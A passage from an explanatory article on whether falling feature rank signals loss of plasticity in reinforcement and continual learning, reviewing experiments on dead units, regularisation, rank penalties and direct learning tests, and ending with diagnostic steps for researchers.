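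Two control experiments narrow down the cause. The collapse disappeared when Kumar and colleagues replaced the bootstrapped targets with the observed total rewards, but it persisted in the grid environment when they reinitialised the network before every round of fitting. A fresh network has not lost any plasticity, so the low rank in that experiment came from fitting bootstrapped targets, not from damage accumulated in the weights.

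*Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) measures the ability to learn directly. It takes Atari networks from different points in training and trains each for 50,000 steps to match the outputs of a randomly initialised network. In most games, later checkpoints matched these outputs modestly less well. The paper also measures rank by counting how many of the features' singular values exceed a fixed cutoff, so this measure of rank falls when all the features shrink toward zero.

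The ability to fit new targets declined even in games with frequent rewards, but the rank fell consistently only in games with rare rewards. Still, in games where the agent stayed below human level, it mostly scored less than half as well as humans when its rank was low. In one run on a version of Pong with rare rewards, the agent began to make progress only after its rank had recovered. Lyle and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently high rank appears necessary for learning but not sufficient. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes cases in which the rank rose while the network became worse at fitting new targets.

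*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) tested the link between rank and score over many more settings. With one algorithm, batches of 32 and a few learning rates, Atari agents with higher rank scored better. The relationship disappeared, and almost reversed, when the study included more models and settings.

The choice of activation function accounts for part of this. In the game Gravitar, networks with above-median rank outscored the rest by 1.15 on a normalised scale if they used ReLU, but by only 0.19 if they used tanh. Some failures also occurred without a drop in rank. In one experiment, Gulcehre and colleagues froze an agent partway through training and continued to train a copy of it on the frozen agent's play. The copy's rank stayed flat while its score collapsed.

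The timing of a fall in rank also matters. In Q-learning with ReLU units, the rank first dropped to a few directions within a handful of updates, without harming the score. It then rose as the agent learned more complex behaviour. In some long runs it collapsed again, usually together with the score. Many units had stopped responding by then, compared with few at the first drop.

### Long sequences of tasks

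Reinforcement learning makes plasticity hard to isolate, because an agent that plays badly also collects worse data. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using long sequences of supervised tasks of equal difficulty. In one sequence, each task was to tell two ImageNet classes apart. An earlier version, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network.

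Dohare and colleagues examined the features most closely on a sequence of 800 tasks, each using the MNIST digits with the pixels shuffled differently. The network had three hidden layers of 2,000 units and trained on each image once per task. Before every task, they used 2,000 images to measure the entropy rank (from unsquared singular values) and the share of dead units, which output zero for every image. They also measured the average size of the weights. As accuracy declined, the rank fell, the weights grew and the share of dead units rose to as much as 25%.

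The paper then compares several training methods. L2 regularisation penalises large weights, and Shrink and Perturb combines this penalty with small random changes to the weights. Continual backpropagation replaces the least-used units with new ones that have random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so each replacement barely changes the network's outputs.

| Method | Entropy rank, compared with plain SGD | Dead units | Loss of plasticity |
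|---|---|---|---|
| Continual backpropagation | Higher | Almost none | None |
| Shrink and Perturb | Lower | Fewer than with SGD | Almost none |
| L2 regularisation | Lower still | Rose over time | Less than with SGD |
| Dropout | Similar | Similar to SGD | More than with SGD |
| Adam | Large early drop | About 60% | Severe |

Judging the methods by effective rank alone would have put them in the wrong order. Shrink and Perturb and L2 regularisation both lowered the rank but preserved more plasticity than plain SGD. Weight size is a better guide here, since the three best methods all kept the weights small. But it doesn't explain dropout, which matched SGD on all three measures and still lost more plasticity.

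Adam lost both rank and plasticity quickly. The comparison didn't include Muon or Shampoo, so it doesn't show whether Muon, which usually gives higher rank than Adam, also keeps networks more plastic. Muon's higher rank isn't enough to conclude that it does, because the results for Shrink and Perturb show that effective rank can't be used to tell which method keeps networks more plastic.

In another experiment, an 18-layer network learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time while continuing to train on the old ones. Its final accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network retrained from scratch, and its rank had fallen. (The paper calls this measure "stable rank" but uses the formula for threshold rank.) Continual backpropagation removed the gap by replacing roughly one unit in the 512-unit last layer every 200 updates. It also kept the rank high and nearly eliminated dead units, so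 the experiment can't show which of these changes helped.

### Raising the rank directly

If low rank causes poor learning, raising it should help. Kumar and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss that pushes the largest and smallest singular values of the features closer together:

$$\mathcal L_p = \sigma_{\max}^2 - \sigma_{\min}^2 .$$

On a small set of recorded Atari play, the penalty improved the standard Q-learning agent, DQN, in all 16 games, with a median gain of 74.5%. It improved CQL, a method designed for recorded data, in 11 of the 16, with a median gain of 14.1%. When agents collected their own data, the penalty raised the median score of Rainbow, a stronger variant of DQN, by 20.6% but lowered that of DQN itself by 11.5%. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty "only addresses a symptom".

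Even the gains from this penalty don't isolate the effect of rank. Halving every feature value cuts the penalty by three quarters but leaves the effective rank unchanged. Some of the improvement could therefore come from smaller features, which may make bootstrapped training more stable. Dividing the penalty by the sum of the squared feature values would remove this confound.

Other interventions suggest that rank is not the main cause. Gulcehre and colleagues added a second training objective that makes an image's features similar to those of an altered copy. A large weight on this objective prevented the rank from collapsing, but the scores got worse.

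Lyle and colleagues attached extra outputs to the network and trained them to keep matching their initial values, a method called InFeR. It tended to raise the rank and improved the average score over 57 Atari games, especially in games where the agent had scored far below human level. To test whether the final layer just needed more varied features, they added the outputs of a random network to its input. This should also have raised the rank of that input, but the agents did no better. InFeR therefore seems to help by changing how the earlier layers learn.

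These experiments suggest that low rank causes a network to lose its ability to learn mainly in extreme cases, when its features have collapsed so far that it can barely distinguish its inputs. At moderate values, rank looks more like a symptom of that loss.

### Dead, dormant and duplicated units

A falling rank can be a by-product of units switching off. A ReLU unit is dead if it outputs zero for every input. It then receives no gradient, so its incoming weights stop changing. A dormant unit has activity close to zero, often relative to the average for its layer. If $n_{\text{dead}}$ of a layer's $d$ units are dead, the rank of its features is at most $d-n_{\text{dead}}$. Gulcehre and colleagues found a strong correlation between the number of dead units and rank. Higher learning rates and smaller batches increased the number of dead units and lowered the rank. With a high enough learning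 rate, the rank also collapsed in networks trained to imitate recorded play, so bootstrapping isn't the only cause.

Dividing the rank by the number of live units helps to distinguish dead units from redundant ones. Suppose 512 independent units have equal variance, so that the rank is 512. If half of them die, the rank falls to 256, but the rank per live unit is still 1. If instead the units become 256 pairs of exact duplicates, the rank also falls to 256, but all 512 units are alive, so the rank per live unit is ½. Reinitialising dead units would help only in the first case.

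A unit that fires on 1% of inputs is still alive and can add a direction to the features, but it learns only from that 1%. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) finds that lowering the effective bias of ReLU units makes their outputs less correlated, so a pressure for diverse features pushes units toward inactivity on most inputs. The rank can then stay high while learning slows.

### High rank in a network that cannot learn

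Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, prove that a network can have almost full rank and still be unable to learn a particular task. For example, a network could have 100 hidden units, one for each of 100 inputs, with half the inputs in each of two classes. Each input sets its own unit to 1 and the 50 units of the other class to 0.02. The output weights are all zero. The entropy rank, computed from unsquared singular values, is 98.6.

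Both classes have the same average features, 0.02 on every unit. When the output weights are zero, their gradient is proportional to the difference between the class averages, which is zero. The gradient for the hidden weights is also zero because the output weights are zero. Gradient descent on the full dataset therefore never changes the weights. A sufficiently wide random network can, with high probability, remove nearly all of the loss in one step.

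Small random batches would break the exact cancellation in this example, but the paper also constructs a regression task on which a network of rank $n-2$, out of a possible $n$, is stuck even with small batches. Both examples are deliberately artificial, but they show that no measure computed without the new task's labels can guarantee that the network will learn the task.

Wang and colleagues propose optimization readiness, a measure that uses the labels. It combines the strength of the gradient on the new task with its consistency across examples, and they prove that it gives a lower bound on the improvement from one gradient step. On slowly changing regression and shuffled MNIST, it was more reliable than measures that ignore the labels, including rank, at ordering checkpoints by their ability to learn.

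### Recent evidence from reinforcement learning

Rank and performance still fall together in some current systems. Pu and colleagues trained a single world model, a network that predicts the results of actions and plans with those predictions, on eight Atari games at once. It learned simple games such as Pong steadily, but its scores on Seaquest and ChopperCommand rose and then collapsed. At the same time, the share of dormant units jumped, the feature vectors grew much longer, and the entropy rank declined.

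Pu and colleagues attribute the collapse to competition between the games' gradients. To reduce this competition, rather than to target the rank itself, they replaced the model's feed-forward layers with a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each input to a few of several parallel subnetworks. With this change, dormant units stayed rare and the length of the feature vectors stayed stable. On 26 games, the redesigned model's mean score was 0.39 of human level, compared with 0.31 for the original. The median was 0.16 for both, so the gain was uneven across games.

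Part of the fall in rank could come from the growth in feature length. If the features grew longer because their mean grew, the uncentred rank would fall even though the inputs were still as easy to tell apart.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measured plasticity without using rank at all. They periodically trained the network on its own current predictions plus a random offset for each input, $y=f_\theta(x)+\sin\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ drawn uniformly from 0 to $2\pi$. The mean of $\sin^2\epsilon$ is ½, so every checkpoint starts from about the same loss. Plasticity is the share of that loss removed in a fixed number of steps:

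$$P=\frac{L_{\text{before}}-L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}.$$

One study trained agents on three simulated control tasks with varying amounts of noise. Reinitialising the networks every 200,000 steps improved performance on the two harder tasks, and the advantage grew as observations became noisier. In the hardest settings, however, the main failure was diverging reward predictions rather than a gradual loss of plasticity. A researcher who monitored only plasticity could misdiagnose those runs.

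### When a falling rank deserves action

A falling rank is a reason to run a direct test, and a failed test is the reason to intervene. In practice:

1. **Ignore the early drop.** Use the level at which the rank settles after the first phase of learning as the baseline.
2. **Check the measurement.** Use the same inputs each time, subtract the mean, and report the rank per live unit. Compare several seeds if possible.
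3. **Test learning directly.** If the rank keeps falling, copy the current network, an earlier checkpoint and a fresh network, and train all three on the next task for the same number of steps. Compare the share of the loss that each removes, as well as the final loss.
4. **Treat the fault.** If the current network learns worse than the other two, look for dead units, growing weights and diverging predictions. Reinitialise dead units, use L2 regularisation or Shrink and Perturb for growing weights, and stabilise the training targets if predictions diverge.
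5. **Repeat the learning test.** A recovered rank doesn't show that the treatment worked.

If the current network passes the learning test, researchers do not need to correct the fall in rank. In Jha and Reagen's long AdamW runs, for example, the widest network lost rank, but longer training still lowered its perplexity. Researchers should also run the test occasionally when the rank is steady, because plasticity can decline without a fall in rank.
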